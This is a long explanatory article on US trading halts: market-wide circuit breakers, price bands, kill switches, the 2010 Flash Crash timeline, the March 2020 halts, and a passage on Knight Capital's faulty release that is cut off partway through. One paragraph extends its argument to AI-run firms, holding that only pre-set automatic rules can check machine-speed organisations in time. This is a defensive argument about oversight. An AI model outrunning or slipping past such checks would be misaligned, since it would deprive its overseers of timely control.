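# Automatic trading halts as checks on organisations that act at machine speed

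## What a trading halt stops, and why speed is the issue

A trading halt is a period in which stock exchanges stop matching buyers with sellers, either in one stock or in all of them. Shareholders keep their shares during a halt, and news keeps arriving. Officials order some halts, while others start automatically when a price or an index crosses a level set in advance. US exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988. People often call them circuit breakers, after the switch that cuts an electric current before the wiring overheats. According to the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, the first known use of the term in this sense was in a presidential task force's January 1988 report on the October 1987 crash.

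On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, more than a fifth of its value. The SEC Historical Society's *10 Years After* compares the size of that autumn's fall to 1929, but calls its speed and the volume of trading extraordinary, and finds no clear trigger for it. (The Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC, regulates US stock markets.) The way an exchange arrives at prices explains how they can fall so far without a clear cause.

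### How a price forms, and how it can collapse

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. These offers are limit orders, in which the trader sets the worst price they will accept. A trader in a hurry instead sends a market order, which trades at the prices available in the book, starting with the best. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

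The lowest asking price for an invented stock is $50.01. The table shows the stock's buy orders on an ordinary afternoon, and again after most of the buyers have cancelled theirs.

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted, ordinary book | Shares wanted, thin book |
|---|---|---|
| $49.99 | 200 | 100 |
| $49.98 | 300 | 0 |
| $49.95 | 500 | 0 |
| $49.50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $45.00 | 2,000 | 100 |
| $0.01 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

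Somebody now sends a market order to sell 800 shares. In the ordinary book, the order sells 200 shares at $49.99, 300 at $49.98 and 300 at $49.95, for an average of about $49.97. In the thin book, it sells 100 shares at $49.99, 100 at $49.50, 100 at $45.00 and the remaining 500 at one cent each. The average drops to about $18.07, and the last recorded price is one cent. The company is worth the same as it was a minute earlier, and the seller is no more eager to sell.

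The thin book lacks liquidity, the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Much of a stock's liquidity comes from market makers, which the SEC's *Market Maker* page defines as firms that stand ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at prices they publish. A market maker in the invented stock might bid $49.99 and ask $50.01, earning two cents on each share it buys and then sells. The danger is that the price falls between the two trades. When a price is falling fast, nearly everyone wants to sell to the market maker, which accumulates shares that are losing value. It can protect itself by bidding lower, bidding for fewer shares or leaving the market. In 2010, a market maker that had to show some price but did not want to trade could also post a "stub quote", an absurd bid such as the one-cent line in the table, assuming no order would ever reach it.

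A stock can also fall because something tied to it has fallen. A stock index is a number computed from the prices of many stocks; the S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies. An index future is a contract in which two parties agree now on a price for an index and settle up at a later date. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds assets, often all the stocks in an index, and issues shares that trade like a stock. Arbitrage means buying something in one market while selling it, or its equivalent, in another, to profit from a difference in price. If an index future drops below the value of the stocks behind it, arbitrageurs buy the future and sell the stocks, which pushes the stocks' prices down too.

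In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, order books in US markets thinned on a large scale. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the official inquiry, described the evidence in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). The E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500, began the day with orders to buy about 100,000 contracts. By mid-afternoon the total had fallen below 50,000, by 2:40 p.m. to about 15,000, and some four minutes later to about 1,000. The future and the largest ETF on the same index each fell 5 percent in five minutes. For most of that afternoon, the orders closest to the current price had stayed steady and the spread had stayed narrow, so a trader who watched only those orders would have seen little wrong.

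Individual stocks followed a few minutes later. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, was down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later, then rose by more than 25 percent in the next five minutes. Berman found it hard to believe that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy the stock at a 23 percent discount. Shares of Accenture, a consulting company, stood at $41.01 at 2:40 p.m. Its finance chief later told regulators about 19 trades of 100 shares each at one cent, according to Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash*.

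SEC staff spent the summer asking trading firms why buyers had disappeared. The firms answered that prices were moving too fast and that they had hit their own internal limits on risk and losses. They could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault, which would have made trading impossible, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, quotes further reasons from the official report. Some firms feared that exchanges would later cancel trades and leave them holding one half of a hedged position, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each firm had a defensible reason to pull back, but prices got worse because so many did so at once.

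Much smaller collapses are common. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, searched the records of 100 heavily traded US stocks for moves of more than 0.8 percent in one direction, over more than ten trades, in under 1.5 seconds. They counted 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 came from American Airlines on a single day, 28 January, during a wave of forced buying by traders who had bet against certain stocks. The remaining 1,017 are still nearly twice the 2014 figure. The biggest moves tended to occur with little trading, and spreads had usually begun to widen before the move started. Both patterns fit gaps in the order book better than a flood of orders. The researchers suspect that cancelled orders caused the gaps, but they could not confirm this because their data showed only the best bid and ask. Their explanation applies equally whether people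 or programs cancelled the orders.

### Who or what decides to stop

*Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020), by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, divides the ways of stopping a market into automatic mechanisms and discretionary powers. It was written in March 2020, just after automatic halts had stopped all US stock trading four times. Trading firms and their brokers also have devices that act on a single trader.

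An automatic halt requires no decision at the moment it starts. People choose the quantity to measure, the trigger and the length of the stop when they write the rule, perhaps years earlier, and software applies it. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, gives the main example. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes, and there are further triggers at 13 and 20 percent. According to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020), central data processors, which combine the prices from all the exchanges, send out a halt message, and the exchanges of the New York Stock Exchange group stop trading every security when they receive it.

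A price band lets trading continue but rules out some prices. Under the US limit up–limit down plan, software calculates a permitted range around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks any trade outside it. People set the rules in advance here too, though the range moves through the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock halts automatically for five minutes.

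Officials can also choose to stop trading after they see something that worries them. The exchange that lists a company may halt its stock while investors digest an announcement. Exchange staff judge how much the news is likely to move the price, and the halt usually lasts less than an hour, according to *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions* from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The SEC has stronger powers under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, which Congress rewrote in the *Market Reform Act of 1990*. It may suspend one stock for up to ten business days, or all trading for up to 90 calendar days provided the President tells it he does not disapprove.

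The SEC has used its single-stock power often in recent months. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) reports that the SEC had suspended trading in 14 companies since September 2025, and that the exchanges then halted nearly all of them with no set end date. Shares in one of the first, the digital marketing company QMMM, had risen almost 1,000 percent in under three weeks before the SEC's order.

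A kill switch stops one firm or one system from trading while everyone else continues. It can be triggered by a person who sees trouble or by a rule, in which case it is a small automatic halt. It is meant to protect the firm, but if the firm is a market maker, its exit also takes liquidity away from others. Berman reported that many firms used their own pauses on 6 May 2010, at different times and in different forms. He compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that people cannot see the field.

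A pre-trade control acts earlier than all of these. It automatically checks each order against limits that people have set in advance, and the order must pass before it enters the market. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) mentions two common checks, one for orders above a maximum size and one for prices too far from the current market. Harm can still build up from orders that each look harmless. On 6 May one large investor sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts in about 20 minutes through a program that fed them to the market in pieces. A cap on the size of each piece might have let them all through. On Berman's account, the program had no limit on price or pace.

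### How long each kind of decision takes

These differences would matter less if markets moved slowly. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) collected 18,520 sudden jumps and drops in US stocks between 2006 and 2011, each lasting under 1.5 seconds. Their two illustrated examples each lasted 25 thousandths of a second. They blame trading programs that crowd into the same strategy, while Henrichs and colleagues point to gaps in the order book. Either way, the event is over before a person could respond.

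In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button as soon as a target appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, and the task required no judgement. Johnson and colleagues cite 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that her king is in checkmate, and about a second for most people to notice a danger and act on it.

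Decisions that need several people take far longer, partly because those people have to be reached. On the day of the 1987 crash, the Treasury Secretary was on a flight to Stockholm and the president of the New York Federal Reserve was in Caracas, according to Financial History (2018). Legislation came three years later, when President George H. W. Bush signed the Market Reform Act on 16 October 1990. In his *Statement on Signing the Market Reform Act of 1990*, he cited the events of 1987 among the reasons for the law.

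| Step | Rough time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic trade | Under a millionth of a second to prepare | A chip announced by 2012, in Johnson and colleagues |
| Person's reaction | 0.2 seconds to press a button, about 1 second to notice and act | Woods and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues |
| Exchange conference call | Minutes at best | Estimate |
| Regulator's order | Days to weeks | The QMMM suspension, in Bloomberg Government |
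| Court case | Months to years, though a judge can issue an emergency order within days | Estimate |
| Statute | Years | October 1987 to October 1990 |

The times in the lower half could be shorter. Section 12(k) lets the SEC suspend a stock without first holding a hearing, so most of the delay comes from noticing a problem and confirming it. The Flash Crash took minutes, which is not especially fast by the standard of the top row. A trader at a desk had time to switch off a program, but a dozen exchanges and two regulators hardly had time to agree on a response.

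The slow institutions also write the rules that the software applies. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC approved trial pauses for single stocks in June 2010, within weeks of the Flash Crash, and on 31 May 2012 it approved the price bands that replaced them. These institutions also take months to study the results. The SEC formally asked the exchanges for a study of the four halts of March 2020 on 17 September 2020, and the exchanges submitted their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) on 31 March 2021.

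The gap between the top and bottom of the table suggests that if an organisation acts through software, only a rule that is already running can stop it in time. This claim would apply well beyond stock exchanges, to any firm that AI systems run. On this view, people may write the rule beforehand and review it afterwards, but any check that waits for them to deliberate will come after the damage.

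## Market-wide halts: the 7, 13 and 20 percent rule

The market-wide circuit breaker is the broadest automatic halt in US markets, stopping trading in every stock and stock option at once. It has halted the market six times, on five days, since it began in October 1988. That is a short record for a rule so often held up as a model, though the exchanges recorded the times of four of the halts to the second.

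### From a falling index to a stopped market

The MWCB Working Group, the exchange officials and trading-firm advisers who studied the halts of March 2020, described how the rule works. At 7:00 a.m. New York time, and again at 8:00, a central data processor takes the S&P 500's value at 4:00 p.m. the day before and calculates the levels 7, 13 and 20 percent below it. Once regular trading opens at 9:30, the processor receives a new index value every second and compares it with those levels.

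Once the index is down 7 percent, the processor sends out a breach message. Each stock's primary listing exchange, the one where the company chose to list its shares, then sends a halt message for that stock. In 2020 this meant more than 9,000 halt messages. Options trading stops too, because the options exchanges' own rules require it to halt when the stock market does. (An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date, and one stock can have hundreds of them.) About 900,000 kinds of option stopped trading in the 2020 halts. Some trades went through before the messages arrived, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them.

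Traders can use the halt to prepare. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the exchanges in its group keep accepting orders for the stocks they list and let traders change or cancel existing orders. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges begin a reopening auction for each stock, which collects the waiting orders and finds a single price at which trading can restart. On the New York Stock Exchange, a market maker assigned to the stock runs the auction by computer, or by hand if the orders are hard to match. On NYSE Arca, another exchange in the group, software accepts only a price within a set range. If it finds none, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

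The halt lasts at least fifteen minutes. Other exchanges do not resume trading a stock until its listing exchange reopens it, and trading in its options does not resume until the stock has a price again.

The 7 and 13 percent triggers apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can halt the market once a day. The 20 percent trigger applies until the 4:00 p.m. close and ends trading for the day. The 3:25 cut-off leaves time to reopen the market after a halt. A halt that began just before 3:25 would end at about 3:40, and the NYSE exchanges hold no reopening auctions after 3:50, when they start preparing for the closing auction.

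### A worked example

Suppose the S&P 500 closes at 6,000 on a Monday. Tuesday's triggers are these:

| Fall from Monday's close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 5,580 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13 percent | 5,220 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20 percent | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

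On Tuesday the index falls to 5,580 at 10:40 a.m. Trading stops, and the auctions begin at 10:55. By noon the index has recovered to 5,700, but at 1:00 p.m. it drops through 5,580 again. This time trading continues, because the 7 percent trigger can halt trading only once a day. At 2:10 the index reaches 5,220 and trading stops for another 15 minutes. After that, only a fall to 4,800 can stop the market. If the index had instead held above 5,580 until 3:30 and then dropped to 5,000, trading would have continued to the close.

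Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the exchanges recalculate the trigger levels every day. If the index closes at 5,300 on Tuesday, Wednesday's triggers are 4,929, 4,611 and 4,240, and Tuesday's losses no longer count. The market could therefore lose 6 percent a day for five days, falling by more than a quarter, without triggering a halt.

The speed of a fall doesn't affect whether trading halts. A drop from 6,000 to 5,580 triggers the same halt whether it takes five hours or five seconds, and a 6 percent drop within one minute doesn't trigger one. The software reacts within seconds, but only to the size of the loss since the previous day's close. This matters for any argument that treats the rule as a model for checking fast machines.

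### How the triggers were set, and how they drifted

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 percent, to 1,738. The S&P 500 future fell nearly 29 percent, losing 80.75 points to end at 201.50, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998). The New York Stock Exchange had no circuit breaker at the time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the future trades, had introduced the contract in 1982 with a daily limit of 3 percent and dropped the limit a year later.

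Parts of the market stopped anyway. The New York exchange's order-routing system could not keep up with the volume, and at one point the CME and the Chicago options exchange suspended trading because more than a fifth of the underlying stocks were not trading. The task force led by Nicholas Brady, a future Treasury Secretary, concluded that planned halts would be better than halts forced by chaos.

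In 1988 a working group of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC proposed stopping trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. The group wanted limits wide enough to "be tripped only on rare occasions", and 250 and 400 points were then falls of about 12 and 19 percent. The New York Stock Exchange adopted these limits that October. The CME set its own triggers at 30 and 50 points in the S&P 500 future rather than using the Dow, so the two markets could in principle stop at different times.

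Another defect of a trigger set in points is that the percentage fall needed to set it off shrinks as the index rises. When the index doubles, the percentage halves, and the Dow nearly quadrupled in nine years.

| Date | Triggers, in Dow points | Dow, roughly | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 | 2,100 | 12 and 19 percent |
| November 1996 | 250 and 400 | 6,100 | 4.1 and 6.6 percent |
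| January 1997 | 350 and 550 | 6,500 | 5.4 and 8.5 percent |
| October 1997 | 350 and 550 | 7,700 | 4.5 and 7.1 percent |

Because the triggers were fixed in points, years of rising share prices made the rule three times as strict without anyone deciding to tighten it. In late 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, the SEC pressed the exchanges to agree on larger triggers, so that trading would stop only for declines of "historic proportions". Neither halt had yet occurred. The exchanges had shortened the halts to 30 and 60 minutes that July, and in January 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. This reversed only a small part of the tightening, and by October further price rises had offset some of the change.

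The same drift had already made a lesser rule take effect too often. Since 1988 the New York exchange had restricted computerised index arbitrage on any day when the Dow moved 50 points. This "collar" was meant for unusual days, but a 50-point move shrank from more than 2 percent of the index at first to about 0.65 percent by October 1997. The Chicago Fed counted about 130 uses of the collar in the six years from 1990 to 1995, and about 310 in 1997 alone, or more than one per trading day.

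The market-wide halt was first used on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which set off the 550-point trigger at 3:30. That trigger called for a one-hour halt, but only half an hour of trading remained, so the market closed for the day. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.2 percent. The next day it regained 337 points on record volume, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*.

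SEC staff who examined the day were unimpressed with the rule. The Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence of the liquidity shortage that would have justified a halt. Many brokers and regulators also suspected that the prospect of a halt had sped up the selling. The rule was applied as written, but its designers probably would not have wanted to stop trading that day.

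The exchanges then set much higher triggers. From 15 April 1998, these were falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow. Once a quarter the exchanges converted the percentages into points, using the previous month's average close, so the point values could drift from the percentages for three months at most. The first values were about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points. A 10 percent fall halted trading for an hour if it happened before 2:00 p.m., for half an hour if it happened between 2:00 and 2:30, and not at all after 2:30.

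These rules were in force on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent in the Flash Crash and no market-wide halt followed. The steepest part of the fall came between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., after the 10 percent trigger had lapsed for the day, so only a 20 percent fall would have stopped the market. The usual explanation, that the index stopped just short of 10 percent, leaves out this time limit.

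On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved the present triggers as a trial. The S&P 500 replaced the Dow, daily calculation replaced quarterly, the halts shrank to 15 minutes and the cut-off moved to 3:25 p.m. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, dates the use of these triggers from 2013. The numbers 7, 13 and 20 did not come from a theory. According to the MWCB Working Group, the 1988 percentages came to seem too high, those of 1997 too low and those of 1998 too high again, and in 2012 the industry in effect split the difference. In support of the 2012 levels, the Working Group notes that the S&P 500 fell 7 percent or more below the previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021.

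The software never had to wait for a decision, but its trigger levels were often out of date. The exchanges took eight years to correct the drift of the 1988 triggers, and then corrected too little of it. They moved faster after the failure of 1997. The present rule was approved two years after the Flash Crash.

### Four halts in ten days

The 2012 triggers were tested in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and governments began to shut their economies. The table gives a timeline of each halt in New York time and shows the index's low and close as falls from the previous day.

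| Date | Halt began | Auctions began | Low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0 percent | −7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6 percent | −9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2 percent | −12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8 percent | −5.2 percent |

The halt of 9 March followed a weekend of bad news about the virus and a collapse in oil prices. S&P 500 futures, which trade through the night, fell 5 percent before morning, the most the CME allowed overnight. They hit the same limit before the halts of 12 and 16 March.

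On 16 March the index's fall reached the 7 percent threshold for a halt one second after the opening. Most stocks in the S&P 500 had not yet completed the auction that sets their first price of the day, so the halt interrupted their opening. After trading resumed, the index's loss for the day reached 12.18 percent, less than one percentage point short of the 13 percent that triggers a second halt.

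After 9 March, several members of the task force that first reviewed the halts doubted that halting trading so early in the day was sensible. The task force considered starting the rule at 9:45, setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, or using the futures price as a sign that a 7 percent fall had already happened and halting only at 13 percent. It rejected all three because the first minutes of trading are often the most volatile and the most likely to bring technical faults, and because the next shock might arrive at 9:29 with no warning overnight. Traders were also familiar with the existing rule by then. Trading resumed fairly smoothly after the halts, and on each of the four days every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

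March 2020 is weaker evidence than it first appears that automatic halts are better than human decisions. On 18 March the market started to slide at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the trigger. On the other three days, futures prices had pointed to a steep fall since the night before. On all four days, NYSE staff had time to open a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing organisations that settle trades before the index had fallen 7 percent. The people on the call could have discussed a halt, though they might have disagreed or hesitated, and the automatic rule removed that risk. 16 March was the only day when the index fell from the opening bell to the trigger too fast for any discussion, and even then they had had all night to think about a halt.

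### The futures halt that staff made by hand

The CME also relied on the conference call to learn of halts in the stock market, because it did not subscribe to the data feeds that carry the breach message. NYSE staff announced each halt on the call. CME staff replied, then manually stopped trading in their stock-index products.

On each of the four days, the CME halted trading about a minute after the breach. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 4,400 futures and options on futures changed hands between the breach and the CME's halt. The CME let those trades stand, while the options exchanges cancelled their late ones. The amount was small, since the large seller of 6 May 2010 sold that many E-Mini contracts about every 70 seconds. Still, as Kodres points out, traders who cannot sell in one market will go to a connected one, which is why the designers of 1988 wanted stocks and futures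 to stop together.

The rule settled whether and when to halt futures trading, so CME staff had no decision to make. In that sense, the futures halt was as automatic as the stock halt. But unlike the stock halt, it needed somebody to hear an announcement and carry out the halt. A halt works at the speed of software only if it needs no human decision or action.

A minute is close to the fastest a manual halt can be. In March 2020 the staff were expecting the halt, the line was open and nobody had to argue about whether to halt trading. The delay did little visible harm then, but in the Flash Crash a large stock's price collapsed within a minute.

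In October 2020, on the task force's advice, the CME widened the overnight limit on its stock-index futures from 5 to 7 percent, so that traders could see before the opening whether a 7 percent fall in stocks was likely. It also now reopens the futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before the stock auctions can begin, so that the futures price can guide the auctions. Neither change removed the manual step, which the MWCB Working Group still described in the present tense in March 2021. None of the group's four recommendations dealt with it.

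### The rule in December 2026

The main triggers have not changed since 2012. The SEC ended the trial and made the rule permanent on 16 March 2022, in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). Exchanges and trading firms rehearse the process with simulated halts. In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation reminded firms of a test on 11 April 2026 and that certain members must take part in at least one test a year.

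There has been no real market-wide halt since 18 March 2020, although the S&P 500 fell sharply twice in November 2026. On 5 November it closed down 4.36 percent at 7,353.73, its largest daily fall since April 2025, according to *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That close was about 200 points above the 7 percent trigger. On 20 November the index fell 3.7 percent.

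Both falls came mainly from companies tied to AI. The Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the first to steep losses in stocks linked to data-centre construction. The agency's report on the second, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), noted that AI companies' high market values give them an outsized effect on the whole market. The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so a fall in only some companies can trigger a market-wide halt. If companies making up a third of the index lost 21 percent and all the others stayed flat, the index would be down 7 percent and trading would stop in every stock, including those that had not moved.

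A larger change is coming outside the rule's hours, as some exchanges plan to trade stocks for 23 hours a day. They expect overnight trading, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., to start on 6 December 2026, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out protections for those hours. Each stock will have a price band, generally 20 percent either side of its earlier prices. The order provides for no market-wide halt overnight, when liquidity is usually thinnest, and no automatic pause when a stock reaches the edge of its band. If the band seems to be keeping a stock from reaching its market price, staff on duty at the listing exchange may choose to halt it, and it then stays halted for the rest of the night session.

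## How fast a check must be

Whether staff on a night desk can halt a stock in time depends on how quickly losses mount while they work. Three delays separate the first harmful trade from the stop. A person or a program has to detect the problem, decide to stop, and then carry out the stop. If losses mount at a steady rate:

loss before the stop = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

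Suppose a faulty trading program loses $1,000 a second. A supervisor notices after a minute, spends two minutes working out whether the fault is real, and takes 20 seconds to log in and switch the program off. The total loss over those 200 seconds is $200,000. If the supervisor had a standing order to switch off first and investigate later, deciding might take five seconds instead of two minutes, and the loss would drop to $85,000. An automatic halt that needed one second to detect the fault and another to act would limit the loss to $2,000.

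A check is speed-matched if it stops the harm before the loss becomes unacceptable. The deadline is the largest acceptable loss divided by the rate of loss. If the firm can bear a loss of $100,000 and the program loses $1,000 a second, all three delays have to fit into 100 seconds. Only the supervisor who has a standing order, and so doesn't need to deliberate, meets that deadline. If the program lost $1,000 a day instead, a committee that met once a week could stop it in plenty of time.

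An automatic halt cuts decision time to almost nothing, but detection can still be slow. On 18 March 2020 the S&P 500 slid for two hours before trading stopped, because the rule triggers a halt only once the index has fallen 7 percent.

### The Flash Crash to the second

The Dow was down 9.1 percent at its low on 6 May 2010, according to Posner in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. By then the 10 percent market-wide trigger had lapsed for the day, but a much smaller automatic halt stopped one futures contract for five seconds.

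The timeline below, in New York time, draws on the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and on records from CME Group, which owns the exchange where the futures contract trades.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:32 | One large investor's program starts selling E-Mini futures |
| 2:45:28 | The E-Mini drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and trading in it pauses |
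| 2:45:33 | E-Mini trading resumes, and the price starts to climb |
| 2:45:47 | 3M, an industrial company, reaches its low of $67.98 |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The large investor's program finishes selling |

The investor was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, according to a New York Times article that Posner summarises. Its $4.1 billion sale took 20 minutes, when a sale of that size would usually take about five hours. But several traders caused the drop at 2:45:28, selling 1,100 contracts between them in that half second and taking a little over 1 percent off the price. The price fell the last 6 points in five thousandths of a second, on the sale of about 400 contracts through stop-loss orders.

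A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Traders use these orders to limit their losses, and many of the orders sell at whatever price is available. When the order book is thin, one stop-loss sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Automatic safeguards that are sensible for each trader can therefore cause a dangerous chain reaction when many traders use them.

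CME's Stop Logic software checks for chain reactions of stop-loss orders before they happen. When a trade is about to set off such orders, the software calculates how far they would move the price. If the move would exceed a set range, which for the E-Mini was 6 points either way, trading pauses. Because the calculation uses orders already in the book, the software can pause trading before a large loss occurs.

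No person could have acted as quickly. The future was losing about 25 points a second during that half second. At the same pace, a delay of one more second, roughly what most people need to notice a danger and react, would have let the price fall another 25 points, or 2.4 percent. The formula doesn't apply to much longer delays, because at 25 points a second the future would have been worthless in under a minute, and buyers would have stepped in long before then.

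### How much the five seconds explain

The case for the pause rests on comparing the market before and after it. For most of that hour the spread was a quarter of a point, but at 2:45:28 it widened to 6.5 points. When trading resumed, CME Group recorded a bid of 1,056.50 and an ask of 1,056.75, so the spread was back to a quarter of a point. The price then rose more than 40 points. CME has an interest in crediting its own software, but these are recorded prices.

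Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, at more than twice the earlier pace. The price rose anyway, so the recovery came from buyers returning. The pause may have brought them back by giving firms that doubted the prices on their screens a few seconds to check them. Or they may have come back because the future had become cheap, in which case they would have returned soon even without a pause.

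The events of one afternoon aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Stop Logic had paused the E-Mini several times before, including in autumn 2008 in what the CFTC and SEC describe as similar conditions, but their preliminary report doesn't compare those falls with any that continued without a pause. It states only that the price rebounded after the five-second pause. It is reasonable to think that the pause interrupted the chain of stop-loss orders, and so contributed a good deal to ending the fall at 2:45:28, before the price went lower. The evidence that the pause caused the 40-point rise is much weaker.

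### Trades at a penny, and trades undone

Some individual stocks kept falling after the E-Mini future began to recover. Accenture traded at one cent more than two minutes later. At that time, no automatic pause for single stocks covered all the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but CME Group found that orders moved to other exchanges, possibly with fewer buyers, and the declines continued.

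About 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 p.m. price. In the other 14 percent, some trades took place at market makers' stub quotes, which were as low as one cent. Short sales made up about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less, so there is almost nothing to gain by selling short at one cent. These sales most likely came from programs selling without a price limit.

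The exchanges then cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. About 70 percent of the affected securities were ETFs. This cutoff was crude. For a stock priced at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16. An investor who sold at $15.50 had the trade cancelled and kept the shares, while a sale at $16.50 stood, at a loss of almost 59 percent from the 2:40 price.

Cancellation is a slow check made by people, but it still removed some of the largest losses, because a stock trade can be reversed for a while after it happens. The delay formula does not account for reversibility. Where harm can be undone, a check that arrives an hour late may be good enough. But the possibility of cancellation also did harm that afternoon, since it was one of the reasons firms gave for pulling back. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC wanted cancellation procedures to be more consistent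 and predictable, so that traders would know beforehand which trades would stand.

### Knight Capital's faulty release

The Flash Crash involved thousands of traders, but on 1 August 2012 a single firm, Knight Capital, caused the damage and suffered most of it. Knight was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

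The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The code ran in SMARS, software that splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends those to exchanges. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once the parent order was filled, and it never tested Power Peg again.

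SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July a technician copied the new code onto them in stages and missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. With the counter gone, it kept sending child orders for customers who already had their shares.

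Knight's faulty code turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

### Where the 45 minutes went

At about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the first bad trade, one of Knight's internal systems began sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the 9:30 opening. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Someone reading one of them at an ordinary human pace might have prevented the entire loss.

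Detection after the opening was not especially slow either. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the systems could not match to any customer's order, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven healthy servers, and orders on those servers began to activate Power Peg too.

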